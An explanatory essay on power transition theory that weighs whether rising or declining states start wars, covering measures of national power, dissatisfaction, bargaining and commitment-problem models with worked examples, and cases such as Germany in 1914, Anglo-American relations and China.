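# Whether rising or declining powers start wars during power transitions

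## What is a power transition, and what is in dispute?

A power transition is a period in which a rising state approaches, and may overtake, the strongest state in an international system or region. Scholars call the strongest state the dominant state, and it has usually shaped the rules under which the others trade, form alliances and settle disputes. A challenger is a state that is strong enough to contest the dominant state's position, or soon will be. Germany became a challenger to Britain before the First World War. The United States overtook Britain in roughly the same era, but the two did not go to war. Much of the current interest in power transitions comes from China's growth since the 1980s.

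The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in 1958 and later developed it with Jacek Kugler and others. Rauch (2018), in *Realism and Power Transition Theory*, sums up its central claims. The international system is usually a hierarchy, led by a dominant state that created the prevailing order and sustains it. Countries grow at different rates, so new powers keep rising. The risk of war is highest when a dissatisfied rising state has caught up with the dominant state or passed it. A state is dissatisfied when it judges that the status quo (the existing distribution of territory, rules, benefits and rank) gives it less than it is due.

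Either side could start a war at that moment. *War and Peace* (Levy 2002), a survey of research on the causes of war, describes how the challenger may fight to bring its benefits into line with its new military strength, or the declining leader may fight to block the challenger while it still can. The main dispute is over which is more likely.

### Measuring relative power

Relative power is a state's power compared with another state's, or as a share of the total. A state can therefore grow richer every year and still decline in relative power. Suppose that a challenger's economy is half the size of the dominant state's and grows by 7 percent a year, while the dominant state's grows by 3 percent. The challenger's economy is 80 percent as large after about 12 years and equal in size after about 18. After 23 years it is a fifth larger, even though the dominant state has nearly doubled its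 own output.

It is harder to decide what to compare. Chan (2014) notes in *So What About a Power Shift?* that some analysts compare trade, currency reserves and output, others military forces, and others intangible qualities such as a government's ability to mobilize its people. Most statistical work uses one of two measures that researchers can compile for many countries over long periods.

One measure of power is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. Organski proposed a similar measure, gross national product, reasoning that a country's output reflects both the size of its population and the productivity of each person. Output also matters because a government that feels threatened can turn civilian wealth into weapons. When comparing countries, economists often adjust GDP for purchasing power, because many goods and services cost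 less in poorer countries. This adjustment raises the figures for countries such as China and India.

The other is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. It has six components, which come from Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, a data set that covers the years 1816 to 2022. Two are demographic (how many people a state has, and how many of them live in cities), two are industrial (its output of iron and steel, and the energy it uses) and two are military (the size of its armed forces, and what it spends on them). For each component, researchers divide a state's figure by the total for all states in that year. The state's CINC score is the plain average of the six shares:

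CINC = (population share + urban population share + iron and steel share + energy share + military personnel share + military expenditure share) ÷ 6

A state with 10 percent of the world's people, 8 percent of its city dwellers, 20 percent of its iron and steel, 18 percent of its energy use, 12 percent of its soldiers and 28 percent of its military spending would score 0.16, or 16 percent of world capability.

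The two measures can give different dates for the same overtaking. The United States passed Britain around 1870 on the economist Angus Maddison's historical estimates of GDP, but in the 1890s on CINC. According to The National Interest's *How Will We Know When China is Number One?*, many scholars choose 1895, when Britain accepted President Grover Cleveland's demand for arbitration of a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana. Yet the United States did not overtake the British Empire militarily until the twentieth century, and London remained the world's financial centre until the 1920s.

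Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Power of Nations*, find that China passed the United States in 1995 on CINC and around 2015 on GDP adjusted for purchasing power. Without that adjustment, China's GDP was still smaller when they wrote. They consider the CINC date plainly wrong, since few people would argue that China has been far more powerful than the United States since 1995, and they rank CINC as the least effective of the measures they compare. Soviet GDP never came close to that of the United States. They think CINC greatly exaggerated Soviet strength because the government put so much of its smaller economy into its armed forces.

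Fisunoglu and colleagues also object that CINC scores change when states enter or leave the international system. A simplified index with two components, steel and population, shows the problem. State A produces 60 percent of the world's steel and has 30 percent of its people, while state B produces 30 percent of the steel and has 60 percent of the people. Each scores 45 percent. Then a new state joins, with no steel industry and as many people as all the existing states together. A's share of population drops to 15 percent and B's to 30 percent, so A scores 37.5 percent and B scores 30 percent. A now appears to be well ahead of B, although neither state's steel output or population has changed.

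GDP also has weaknesses as a measure of power. A large, poor population can produce a great deal in total but consume nearly all of it, leaving little for a government to spend on power. Some researchers therefore subtract a subsistence allowance for each inhabitant. Fisunoglu and colleagues question this adjustment because North Vietnam was far poorer than South Vietnam yet mobilized its people effectively. They prefer to weight GDP by a government's capacity to raise taxes, and on that measure China was approaching the American level around 2019. Chan objects more broadly that Portugal, the Netherlands and England all rose to the top of the world economy while much larger neighbours did not. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* similarly argues that both GDP and CINC emphasize size and neglect efficiency. The choice of measure also affects research on war. *Testing Power-Transition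 Theory Using Alternative Measures of National Capabilities* (de Soysa, Oneal and Park, 1997) found that the strength of the evidence for the theory depends on which measure is used.

### Rank and trend

"Leading" and "trailing" describe a state's rank at a given time, while "rising" and "declining" describe whether its share of power is growing or shrinking. All four combinations occur, but writers often treat every leading state as declining and every trailing state as rising.

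| | Rising | Declining |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading** | The United States in the early 1990s, compared with Russia | Britain around 1900, as the leading naval and financial power, compared with the United States |
| **Trailing** | China in the 1990s, by GDP, compared with the United States | The Soviet Union in the late 1980s, compared with the United States |

Whether a state is rising or declining depends on which state it is compared with. The United States gained enormously relative to Russia when the Soviet Union collapsed, but Rauch points out that the American economy grew more slowly than China's in every year from 1990 to 2013. In the early 1990s the United States was therefore a leader that was rising relative to Russia but declining relative to China.

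Germany in 1914 is the hardest case to classify. Its industry and navy had grown quickly, making it a rising challenger to Britain. It also had the most formidable army in Europe, but its leaders saw that Russia was growing stronger. Levy observes that balance-of-power theorists tend to focus on Europe and its armies, whereas hegemony theorists tend to focus on the whole world and on finance, trade and naval power. Historians considering the same German government and the same decisions can therefore blame the war on either a rising or a declining Germany.

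The distinction also changes what a theory predicts. Britain in 1900 was both the leading state and in decline, so a theory that leading states start wars and a theory that declining states start wars make the same prediction about it. Their predictions differ for the Soviet Union in the late 1980s, which was declining but ranked second.

### Parity, overtaking and preventive war

Parity is rough equality of power between two states. Rauch gives the usual convention, which allows a difference of 20 percent either way, so a state with 100 units of power is at parity with any state that has between 80 and 120. Many researchers use only the lower limit and say parity begins when the challenger reaches 80 percent of the dominant state's power. Overtaking happens when the challenger's measured power passes the dominant state's. In the example of the two growing economies, overtaking comes in about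 year 18, and parity lasts from about year 12 to year 23. A challenger can reach parity and then fall back without overtaking.

Writers often confuse parity with a balance of power. Parity is equality between individual states, whatever their alliances, while a balance of power is equality between the main alliances. There can be a balance without parity if one state is far stronger than any other but faces a coalition as strong as its own side. Rauch stresses the difference because the two schools of thought draw opposite lessons from equality. Balance-of-power theorists think that an equilibrium keeps the peace. Organski thought that a large imbalance does, because the stronger side can get what it wants without fighting and the weaker side would be foolish to fight, whereas near parity each side can hope to win.

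A state starts a preventive war because it fears a long-term loss of power that would leave it fighting or bargaining from a weaker position later. A preemptive attacker, by contrast, believes that the enemy is about to strike. A state can have a preventive motive even when the two sides are far from equal in power. Levy's clearest example of military action that came almost entirely from fear of a power shift is Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Iraq was not about to overtake the leading power of the international system, but the Israeli government worried about how much worse its own position would be if Iraq acquired nuclear weapons.

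### The rival predictions

Power transition theorists expect the challenger to attack. In Rauch's account, the existing order favours the state that built it and that state's allies, while rising states are at a disadvantage or believe they are. The dominant state will not willingly give up this order, so a dissatisfied challenger has to use force to replace it, and parity gives the challenger a reasonable chance of winning. A satisfied rising state can overtake the dominant state peacefully. Popular versions of the argument tend to leave out the condition that the challenger must be dissatisfied. Rauch, in *Beyond Peace and War*, quotes the former American official Susan Shirk's statement that "history teaches us that rising powers are likely to provoke war", and he suggests that many such warnings rest on a very incomplete understanding of the theory.

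Theorists of preventive war expect the declining state to attack. Dale Copeland, whose dynamic differentials theory is the best-known version of this view, expects the attacker to be a leading military power that foresees its own decline. Chan cites Copeland's argument that fear of decline disposed German leaders to fight in both world wars. The German chancellor in 1914, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, reportedly said that his generals believed they could still win in July of that year but would not be able to once Russia completed its railways in 1916. Chan adds that rising states have a reason for restraint, because their leaders should become more attached to the international order that has helped them rise.

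Other scholars doubt that knowing which state is rising or declining helps much in predicting which will attack. Chan argues that we can learn little about a government's intentions by counting its battleships, just as knowing that a person can afford a house hardly tells us that she will buy one. Few people predicted turmoil when Germany reunified or when the Soviet collapse left the United States without a rival, though both events shifted power a great deal. Governments also cause trouble while their position worsens, as those of Iran and North Korea have. Levy similarly thinks that fear of a power shift leads to preventive war only where there is already hostility or a conflict of interests. He finds it unlikely that Israel would have bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981 if it had belonged to Egypt.

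Scholars who agree about the facts of a war can still disagree about which of these predictions it supports, because different states may have the motive for war, supply the means to fight it and attack first. In 1914 Austria-Hungary attacked first, when it declared war on Serbia and shelled Belgrade. It could hardly have risked a wider war with Russia without the German army's support. In the interpretation Levy calls standard, Germany's fear of a rising Russia turned the crisis into a preventive war. A researcher who records only the first attack will therefore list Austria-Hungary as the initiator, while one who looks for the government that wanted the war, or made it possible, may well list Germany.

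## Why would a dissatisfied rising power start a war?

Organski introduced power transition theory in a textbook, *World Politics*. More than twenty years later, *The War Ledger* (Organski and Kugler 1980) traced major wars to a difference in how fast the dominant state and its challenger grow. Its argument begins with the structure of the international system and ends with the challenger's decision to attack.

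### From growth to war

Organski pictured international politics as a hierarchy, a pyramid with the dominant state at the top, a few great powers beneath it and many weaker states below them. Most other theories of international relations start from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. The dominant state arranges the system to suit itself through treaties, trade rules and international organizations. Rauch notes that the dominant state and its allies often have a disproportionate share of the votes in these organizations. The United States, for example, has about a sixth of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, enough to block its most important decisions, which need 85 percent.

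States move up the pyramid mainly through their own economic growth. Organski thought industrialization had made alliances and conquests less important than a state's own output and its government's ability to draw on it. This growth comes at different times in different countries, and other governments can do little to stop it short of war. The political scientist Tadeusz Kugler points out that China had the people and territory to be a major power long before it became one (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020, *Roundtable XII-2*, a set of reviews of a book by Steve Chan). Its government's economic policies held it back until the reforms of the late 1970s.

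P2P Foundation's *A. F. K. Organski's Power Transition Theory* quotes Organski's remark that powerful and dissatisfied nations have usually reached full strength after others had set up the international order and divided up its benefits. Germany, for example, unified only in 1871 and became an industrial power when Britain and France already had large empires.

The dominant state can ignore complaints from weak states, but it can less easily ignore those from a state that is nearly its equal and could win a war. The winner of such a war will write the rules for dividing benefits among states in future, so more is at stake than the current division.

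Levy, who also contributed to the roundtable, objects that power transition theory lacks a theory of bargaining. War harms both sides, so two governments that both see the change in power ought to be able to agree on new rules instead of fighting. Organski's followers have not explained well why governments fail to reach such agreements. Levy thinks most of them have been more interested in testing whether power transitions lead to war than in working out how.

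### Why parity is dangerous

Organski's claim that parity leads to war depends on what each state already has. Suppose that control of the international order is worth 100 units, all held by the dominant state, and that each side loses 30 units by fighting, whoever wins. A challenger with a 20 percent chance of winning can expect to gain 20 units and lose 30, so it keeps the peace. At parity its chance rises to 50 percent, and its expected gain of 50 units exceeds the loss. The dominant state has no reason to attack in either case. Even with an 80 percent chance of victory, a war would leave it with 50 units on average (80 less the 30 lost in fighting), half of what it already has.

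Balance-of-power theorists expect a very strong state to want more than it has. If the stronger state in this example has only 20 of the 100 units, a war it has an 80 percent chance of winning would raise its expected holding to 50. Against an equally strong opponent, its chance of winning would be 50 percent and its expected holding would be 20, so it would have no expected gain from war. Much of the disagreement between the two schools is therefore about whether the strongest state is satisfied.

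Past alliances suggest that the two theories may also fit different settings. Levy reports in DiCicco and colleagues that over the past five centuries the great powers have generally allied against any state that threatened to dominate continental Europe, but have rarely allied against the leading power in the global system. Organski and his followers were thinking of Britain and the United States, which led the world in trade, finance and naval power. States may fear a neighbour with an overwhelming army more than a distant state with the largest navy and the biggest banks.

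In 2003, William Reed offered another explanation for why parity is dangerous. According to Fogg's *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (2009), Reed argued that governments find it hardest to judge each other's strength and resolve when they are nearly equal in power. Each may then overestimate its chances and refuse terms that it would accept if it knew more. This would make war more likely near parity, but it gives no reason to expect the rising state, rather than the declining one, to start it.

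### Dissatisfaction as the trigger

In power transition theory, parity gives the challenger an opportunity to fight and dissatisfaction gives it a motive. J. Patrick Rhamey, who defends the theory in DiCicco and colleagues, argues that war is more likely when two states are at parity or when one of them is dissatisfied, and especially likely when both are true. He stresses that parity does not itself cause dissatisfaction. A government can therefore become much stronger without coming to resent the existing order.

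A state may be dissatisfied because it wants territory, better terms of trade or more votes in international organizations. *Power Transitions, Status Dissatisfaction, and War* (Greve and Levy, 2017) argues that discontent with status is also an important and neglected part of dissatisfaction.

Not every dissatisfied state becomes revisionist and tries to change the international order. Small and medium powers usually lack the strength, and Levy adds that a great power may have the strength but still choose a strategy with less risk of war. To explain why only some dissatisfied states become revisionist, Rauch proposes another variable, "will to power", which covers how active a state is abroad, whether it has a particular international order in mind, and how willing it is to use force. He uses dissatisfaction to predict the direction of a state's foreign policy, and will to power to predict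 whether the state will do much to pursue it.

### The peaceful rise of the United States

The United States is the theorists' standard example of a satisfied rising power. Ronald Tammen and other power transition theorists (2000, quoted by Levy in DiCicco and colleagues) say its GDP overtook Britain's between 1875 and 1880. They think the two countries stayed at peace because both supported the order Britain had built. They point to the countries' similar institutions, America's separation from European politics and the profits British investors made in America. British leaders could see that the Americans were content, so they worried less about American growth.

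Britain and the United States had a tenser relationship than this account suggests. They came close to war in 1861, when an American warship stopped the British mail steamer *Trent* and seized two Confederate envoys, and they quarrelled again over the Venezuelan border in 1895. Chan argues that the case counts against power transition theory because the two states never fought over the transition. Levy disagrees because, under the theory, dissatisfaction is nearly necessary for war between great powers. The United States arguably wanted a larger share of the benefits of the existing order and did not want to replace it.

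Levy is right that the case is consistent with the theory, but it is also consistent with several other explanations of the peace. By the time of the Venezuelan dispute, Germany was a greater threat to Britain than the United States was. Holmes (2014) observes that Britain faced three rising powers at the end of the nineteenth century (Germany, Japan and the United States) and that Germany, the only one it fought in the First World War, was also the only one nearby. Distance cannot be the whole explanation, because Japan attacked British possessions in Asia in 1941. Power does not always pass peacefully between two trading nations, either. England replaced the Netherlands as the leading commercial and naval power in the seventeenth century, and the two fought a series of wars over trade and control of the sea.

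Rauch doubts that the growth of the American economy was a power transition at the time. The United States stayed out of European politics long after it had become the strongest state. He calls a transition "eschewed" when the rising state is satisfied and does not want to lead, and "missed" when it is dissatisfied but lacks the will to act. He thinks the real transition came later, and it too was peaceful. Schake's *A Tale of Two Hegemons* describes one of its major events, the naval conference that the United States convened in Washington in 1921. Britain and the other naval powers agreed there to stop building battleships for ten years and to reduce their fleets to fixed ratios, which made the American navy equal to the British.

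### Measuring dissatisfaction

Researchers who want to test the theory on many countries need a sign of dissatisfaction that they can observe before a war begins. One common method is to compare a state's alliances with those of the dominant state, on the assumption that states with the same friends want the same kind of order. The researcher gives each state a score for its commitment to every other state, for example from 0 for no alliance to 3 for a defence pact. A widely used formula then turns the differences between the two sets of scores into a single number:

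similarity = 1 − 2 × (sum of the differences ÷ largest possible sum)

The result runs from −1 for opposite alliances to 1 for identical ones. Suppose there are four other states, A, B, C and D. The dominant state has defence pacts with A and B, and the rising state has defence pacts with A and D. Their scores differ by 3 for B and 3 for D, a total of 6 out of a possible 12, so the similarity is 0.

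Alliances are a poor guide to what a government thinks of the international order, because governments usually make them for protection against particular enemies. Britain had few alliances in the early 1890s and the United States had none. The formula would give both a high score simply because they had avoided commitments.

Other researchers measure dissatisfaction by looking for unusual arms build-ups. In 1996, Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner treated an extraordinary increase in a challenger's military spending as evidence that it was committed to changing the status quo. A government that plans to fight will need weapons, so this indicator is closer to the decision for war than a list of allies is. But a satisfied state may also rearm because it fears a neighbour. If researchers measure power with CINC, which includes military spending and the number of soldiers, the same build-up raises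 a state's scores for both power and dissatisfaction, and they cannot easily separate the effects of the two.

Votes in the United Nations reveal more about a government's opinions, but there are none from before 1946, so they can't be used to study Germany before either world war or the United States as it overtook Britain. Many of the resolutions are also symbolic, and a government can vote against the dominant state with almost no consequences. The cost of borrowing is another proposed indicator, presumably because states that do well under the existing order can borrow cheaply. But interest rates also depend on a government's debts and its record of repaying them.

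Levy writes in DiCicco and colleagues that every attempt to measure dissatisfaction has met substantial objections, though he is more hopeful about Susan Sample's 2018 measure. He suspects this is why many tests of the theory leave dissatisfaction out. Such tests can show whether parity is dangerous in general, but not whether it is dangerous only when the rising state is dissatisfied.

### Is the argument circular?

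These difficulties lead critics to call the theory circular. Organski and Kugler wrote that satisfied powers do not fight. If a historian's only evidence that a state was dissatisfied is that it went to war, no war could disprove that claim.

Germany is an example. According to *Adjusting Power Transition Theory*, the theory's supporters count the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 and the two world wars among its main successes, and they say Prussia or Germany started all three. Yet their standard account treats the Weimar Republic, the German democracy of 1919 to 1933, as satisfied. Weimar governments wanted to end reparations and recover land that Germany had lost to Poland, so the only apparent reason to call them satisfied is that they did not go to war over these aims. The article proposes that theorists treat satisfaction as a matter of degree and stop analysing complicated relations among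 several powers as contests between two. Theorists could then describe a Weimar government as dissatisfied, but less so than Hitler's, and as facing several stronger opponents at once.

Supporters of the theory reply that dissatisfaction can be defined independently of war. Weak states are often dissatisfied but do not attack the dominant state. Parity and dissatisfaction are separate conditions, so a researcher can measure both in advance and look for dissatisfied challengers that kept the peace or satisfied ones that attacked. Rhamey adds that some exceptions do not necessarily disprove a probabilistic theory.

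This is a good answer for studies that measure dissatisfaction before a war, but not for historical accounts that infer it from what happened next. Even Rhamey concedes that his colleagues have not fully solved the problem of measurement. Rauch's will to power has the same problem, since a historian could explain any peaceful transition by saying that the rising state lacked the will. Until researchers agree on how to recognize a satisfied state in advance, famous cases such as Germany and the United States are more useful as illustrations of the theory than as tests of it.

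### Before or after overtaking?

Power transition theorists also disagree about when the challenger attacks. Organski wrote in 1958 that it attacks before overtaking the dominant state, to speed up the transition and claim the benefits it thinks it deserves. He based this on only a handful of cases from the 1930s. He and Kugler then studied the question more thoroughly for *The War Ledger* and concluded that the challenger attacks after overtaking. In the earlier example of the two growing economies, Organski's first version puts the war between about year 12 and year 18, and his later version after year 18.

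Later work has not settled the matter. Levy points out in DiCicco and colleagues that Tammen's 2000 book explains the danger by saying that overtaking gives the challenger a fair chance of victory. But a few pages later, the book reports that the newest research finds war more likely before overtaking and less likely afterwards. The answer can also depend on how power is measured. An Anglo-American war in 1880 would have come after the United States overtook Britain in GDP but before it did so in CINC.

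The stronger state has the better chance of winning, so timing affects which state is likely to attack. A challenger that attacks before overtaking the dominant state is still the weaker side and will probably lose. Organski himself called such an attack foolish, and the challenger would seem to have good reason to wait. The dominant state, by contrast, may see this period as its last chance to win. *The War Ledger* allows for both possibilities. In a passage quoted on the P2P Foundation page, Organski and Kugler write that a state's growth either frightens others into trying "to reverse this gain by war" or leads the growing state to attack to make its advantage permanent.

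Tammen and his colleagues argue that the dominant state will still hold back from preventive war, because attacking would break the rules it has written for others and could split its alliance of satisfied states. Levy doubts that these worries are among the main reasons for restraint, and he asks why the allies would mind a broken rule more than a new order under a hostile power. Lemke defends the theory differently. According to Fogg, he accepts that the rising state does not always begin the war but holds that it usually provokes it. This makes the theory harder to refute, because a critic who shows that the dominant state attacked first must also show that the challenger did not provoke the attack.

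DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, assessed the theory by the standards of the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a research programme progresses if its revisions lead to new, testable predictions and degenerates if they merely explain away failures. They judged the programme generally progressive but found signs of degeneration in its treatment of when wars begin, who starts them and how power shifts cause them. Rhamey replies that the core of the theory is only that parity makes war more likely, and that this would stand whatever researchers find about timing. He is entitled to define the theory that way, but we could not predict from the core claim alone which side would attack.

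### Regional hierarchies

Transitions at the top of the international system are rare, so researchers have few cases to study. Lemke extended the theory by proposing that the global hierarchy contains many smaller regional ones, each with its own dominant state and its own status quo, such as the location of borders or control of a river. A dissatisfied local challenger that reaches parity with the local leader should be dangerous for the same reasons as a global challenger.

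To decide which states belong to the same hierarchy, Lemke and Werner estimated how far each state could project military power. They assumed that a state's strength declines with distance, and they adjusted the distance for terrain and for how many miles a force could travel in a day. They estimated travel speeds in earlier periods from documents such as missionaries' records. States that could reach one another by this measure belonged to the same hierarchy. Lemke and Werner began with South America, and Lemke later covered most of the world outside Europe and North America. Other theorists have used the idea to explain the Iran-Iraq War and the wars between India and Pakistan.

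DiCicco and Levy cite regional hierarchies as an example of progress because the idea produced new predictions about countries that Organski had not considered. Fogg, in an MIT student thesis, criticizes the sharp boundaries between these hierarchies. Lemke put China and India in separate hierarchies because the Himalayas lie between them, but they fought a war across those mountains in 1962. Fogg suggests measuring how much each pair of states can influence each other. France and Germany would score very high, and Oman and Venezuela close to zero.

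The regional version also helps explain some cases that fit the original theory poorly. Organski and Kugler included the Franco-Prussian War and the Russo-Japanese War (1904–1905) in their study, although none of the four states was trying to replace Britain or its global order. Levy agrees with Chan that Germany's main aim in both world wars was to dominate the European continent. The dominant global power may still be drawn into a regional war, as Britain was, because it fears what a state that controlled the continent could do next. Levy thinks researchers have neglected this interaction between regional and global power. It bears directly on China, which might seek to lead East Asia without wanting to change the rules for the rest of the world.

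### When the dominant state wants to change the rules

Power transition theorists usually assume that the dominant state is satisfied with the order it built. Chan objects that researchers should test this assumption against evidence. In a summary of his work for a seminar at RSIS, a graduate school in Singapore, he compares American and Chinese official statements, participation in international institutions and agreements, and votes in the United Nations. He concludes that a dominant state can abandon and even dismantle an order it once supported. According to Ja Ian Chong, another reviewer in DiCicco and colleagues, Chan considered the United States during Donald Trump's first administration far more revisionist than China, and found the evidence that China wanted to overturn the status quo inconclusive at best.

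Rauch explains that a satisfied dominant power might become dissatisfied over a long period of dominance, because the institutions it founded can develop in ways it did not intend and its own interests can change. He notes that the United States has arguably defied the rules of its own order many times in recent decades. A post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, notes that power transition theory technically allows for a revisionist dominant power that attacks a rising one, though most scholars in the field presume that the United States supports the status quo.

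The same presumption affects measures of dissatisfaction. As an article in E-International Relations explains, many of them record how closely a state resembles the dominant one. If the United States leaves a treaty that China stays in, such a measure may show that China has become less satisfied, although only the United States changed its policy.

Levy finds Chan's case about the United States powerful but expects scholars to keep debating Chan's view of China. Part of the difficulty is that the status quo has several elements, so a state can support the rules of trade and still want a neighbour's territory. China's record in international institutions is therefore little guide to what it would do over Taiwan or the South China Sea. Similarly, American withdrawals from agreements do not show that the United States would fight to change the rules.

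If Chan is right, though, the dominant state also has a motive for war that only the challenger has in the standard version of the theory. In the earlier example, the leader had no reason to attack because it already had all 100 units. But a leader that believes the order now favours others may be willing to use force to change the rules while it is still the stronger side.

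## Why not wait, if time is on the rising power's side?

A challenger still weaker than the dominant state has good reason to wait, as Organski recognized when he called an early attack foolish. Even after overtaking the dominant state, it can expect its lead to keep growing, and it may get what it wants without fighting. These reasons to wait are the main logical objection to the claim that rising states start wars. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell expressed this reasoning mathematically by treating war as a failure of bargaining.

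### Why there is usually a deal to be made

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that because war is costly, both sides would do better to agree beforehand to whatever settlement it would produce. A theorist who shows that a state expects to gain from a war must therefore also explain why the two governments did not find a deal that both preferred.

In Fearon's example, two states can divide $100 if they agree on a split. Either can instead start a fight for the whole sum, which costs each side $20 and gives each a 50 percent chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each side ($50 less the $20 cost), so both prefer any division that gives each more than $30. In general, if state A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost the two sides cA and cB as fractions of the prize, both are better off with any division that gives A a share between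 p − cA and p + cB than with war. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and its width is the sum of the two sides' costs.

A dissatisfied challenger can be bought off in the same way. If the existing order gives it only $10 of the $100, it would rather fight. But the dominant state can raise the challenger's share to $31 and keep $69, more than twice what it could expect from a war. Powell (2006) shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the dominant state in this kind of model always prefers to make the concession, however large, as long as war is costly and both sides have the same information. A dissatisfied challenger at parity should then get a revised order without a war. This makes precise Levy's complaint that power transition theory lacks a theory of bargaining.

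Reed thought parity was dangerous because governments do not always have the same information. If the dominant state underestimates a challenger, the challenger cannot correct the mistake just by describing its own strength, since a weak state would make the same claims to get a better deal. Fearon suggests that a rising state may therefore fight to prove that it is stronger than others realize. This could explain some attacks by rising states, although a few more years of growth might prove the same point without a war.

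### When the declining state attacks

Even with full information, a deal that both states prefer to war may fail because one of them will later have the power and the incentive to break it. Theorists call this a commitment problem. Both states may want the rising state to promise never to exploit its future strength, but as Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both also know that the promise will be worthless once the rising state has overtaken the other.

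Fearon argues that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not necessarily an invasion. Before 1914, for example, Russia might have liked to promise not to use its growing army to press Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but no one could have enforced that promise. Once Russia was stronger, Austria-Hungary would have had to tolerate a more aggressive Russian policy even if Russia never attacked.

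Whether a declining state attacks preventively depends on how war now compares with the best peace it could hope for. Let the whole prize be worth 1 in each period, and let power shift once, after the first period. The rising state's chance of winning a war is p1 before the shift and p2 after it. The first period counts for 1 − d of the total payoff and all later periods together count for d, where d is between 0 and 1. All payoffs are averages per period, and war lowers the declining state's payoff by cD and the rising state's by cR.

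If the declining state attacks at once, it wins with probability 1 − p1 and can expect

war now = 1 − p1 − cD

If it keeps the peace, the most it can get in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. After the shift, the rising state could fight and expect p2 − cR, so it will not settle for less. This leaves at most 1 − p2 + cR for the declining state. Weighting the two parts gives

best peace = (1 − d) × 1 + d × (1 − p2 + cR) = 1 − d·p2 + d·cR

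The declining state attacks if war now is worth more than the best peace, which simplifies to

d·p2 − p1 > cD + d·cR

The left side is the shift in power, with the future chance of victory discounted. The right side comes from the costs of war that peace would avoid. When governments are very patient, d is close to 1, and the declining state attacks if the odds shift by more than the combined costs of war.

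Suppose the rising state has a 30 percent chance of winning now, d is 0.9, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. The result then depends on how strong the rising state will become.

| Average payoff per period | Later chance of victory 0.7 | Later chance of victory 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Declining state, war now | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Declining state, best possible peace | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Rising state, war now | 0.20 | 0.20 |
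| Rising state, least it can secure by waiting | 0.54 | 0.36 |

If the rising state's chance of winning a war will grow to 70 percent, no believable offer will satisfy the declining state. If it will grow only to 50 percent, a deal is possible. The rising state would gain by waiting in both cases, even if it got nothing in the first period, but in the first case the declining state attacks rather than let it wait.

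Whether the declining state attacks can depend on how the two sides bargain as much as on how far power shifts. These figures assume that the rising state leaves the declining state as much as it credibly can. In Fearon's own version, the rising state makes every demand, and after the shift it keeps everything the two sides save by avoiding war. The declining state could then expect only 0.46 from peace even if its rival's chance of winning will be 50 percent, so it would attack then too.

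A rising state might avoid an attack by limiting its own growth. With the other figures unchanged, the declining state has no reason to attack if its rival's later chance of victory stays below about 54 percent. A rising state that stopped there could expect about 0.40, twice what it would get from a war now. Fearon sees something similar in the old European custom of compensation, under which a state that gained territory was expected to let others make comparable gains. But economic growth is harder to limit or trade than soldiers and land, and other governments would have to be able to verify the limit.

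### What the model leaves out

The derivation assumes that the declining state can take the whole prize if it wins before the shift. In practice, a state that starts a preventive war can often expect to gain much less. Britain might have sunk the German fleet in 1905, but German shipyards could have built another. An attack that destroys a rival's weapons but leaves its population and industry intact only delays the shift.

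The model also assumes that the victor keeps the prize for good. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard account does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. Germany lost the First World War and was strong enough to start another war 21 years later. If victory brings only a temporary advantage, an attack is worth less than the formula implies, so the declining state must expect a larger shift in power to justify attacking.

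The model also leaves out what governments spend on forces to deter an attack, and this expense can make war more likely. Powell shows that a state may prefer to fight if deterring a rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. In the example with the smaller shift, the best peace was worth 0.64 to the declining state, and war was worth 0.60. If deterrence cost that state 0.05 in every period, and victory would end the expense, it would do slightly better to attack.

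The model's most serious mismatch with power transitions is speed. In the model, all the change happens in one period, whereas a challenger usually takes decades to catch up. A declining government that loses only a little ground each year might seem to have no single moment when it must act. Powell therefore emphasizes large, rapid shifts.

The political scientist Colin Krainin extended the analysis to shifts that last for many periods and found that slow ones can also cause preventive war. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the rising state's chance of victory grows by four percentage points a year, from 30 to 70 percent over ten years, and governments give each year 0.98 times the weight of the year before. No single year's change is large enough to satisfy the condition. But after ten years, the weight on the future is still about 0.82 (0.98 to the tenth power). Even if the declining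 state could hold the whole prize for those ten years, peace would be worth no more than 0.51 to it on average, while war now would be worth 0.60.

This result holds only if the declining state is patient. With a weight of 0.9 a year, losses ten years away count for so little that peace could be worth as much as 0.76, and the declining state has no reason to fight. Krainin's result therefore makes the model relevant to slow economic transitions only when governments plan far ahead and trust their forecasts. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, whose work Political Violence at a Glance discusses, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military programmes, not economic growth. A government may find it easier to justify a war to stop a rival's nuclear programme than one to prevent ten years of faster growth.

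### Powers that are about to peak

The case for waiting depends on the rising state continuing to rise. If its leaders expect it to lose ground soon, it counts as a declining state in the model and has the same incentive to attack, even if it has spent the past fifty years catching up.

The political scientists Hal Brands and Michael Beckley apply a version of this argument to China in *China Is a Declining Power—and That's the Problem* (2021), saying that the United States should prepare for a major war because its rival is declining. In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), Beckley argues more generally that for the past 150 years, the most dangerous countries have been those whose long booms were giving way to slower growth. The boom gave them the means to challenge other states, and the slowdown gave them a motive to expand in the hope of restoring growth. The John Locke Foundation quotes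 the article's definition of a peaking power as a rising power whose boom has "slowed but not yet stopped".

Beckley's best-known examples are Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941. In an interview with Tufts Now (2022), he said both countries struck out to gain power and prestige. He thought China would have an opportunity to use force against Taiwan during the 2020s because the United States and Taiwan had not yet adapted to China's military strategy. The Strategist's review of Brands and Beckley's book *Danger Zone* describes their China as both rising and declining, because its armed forces are still gaining strength while its economy and population are already declining.

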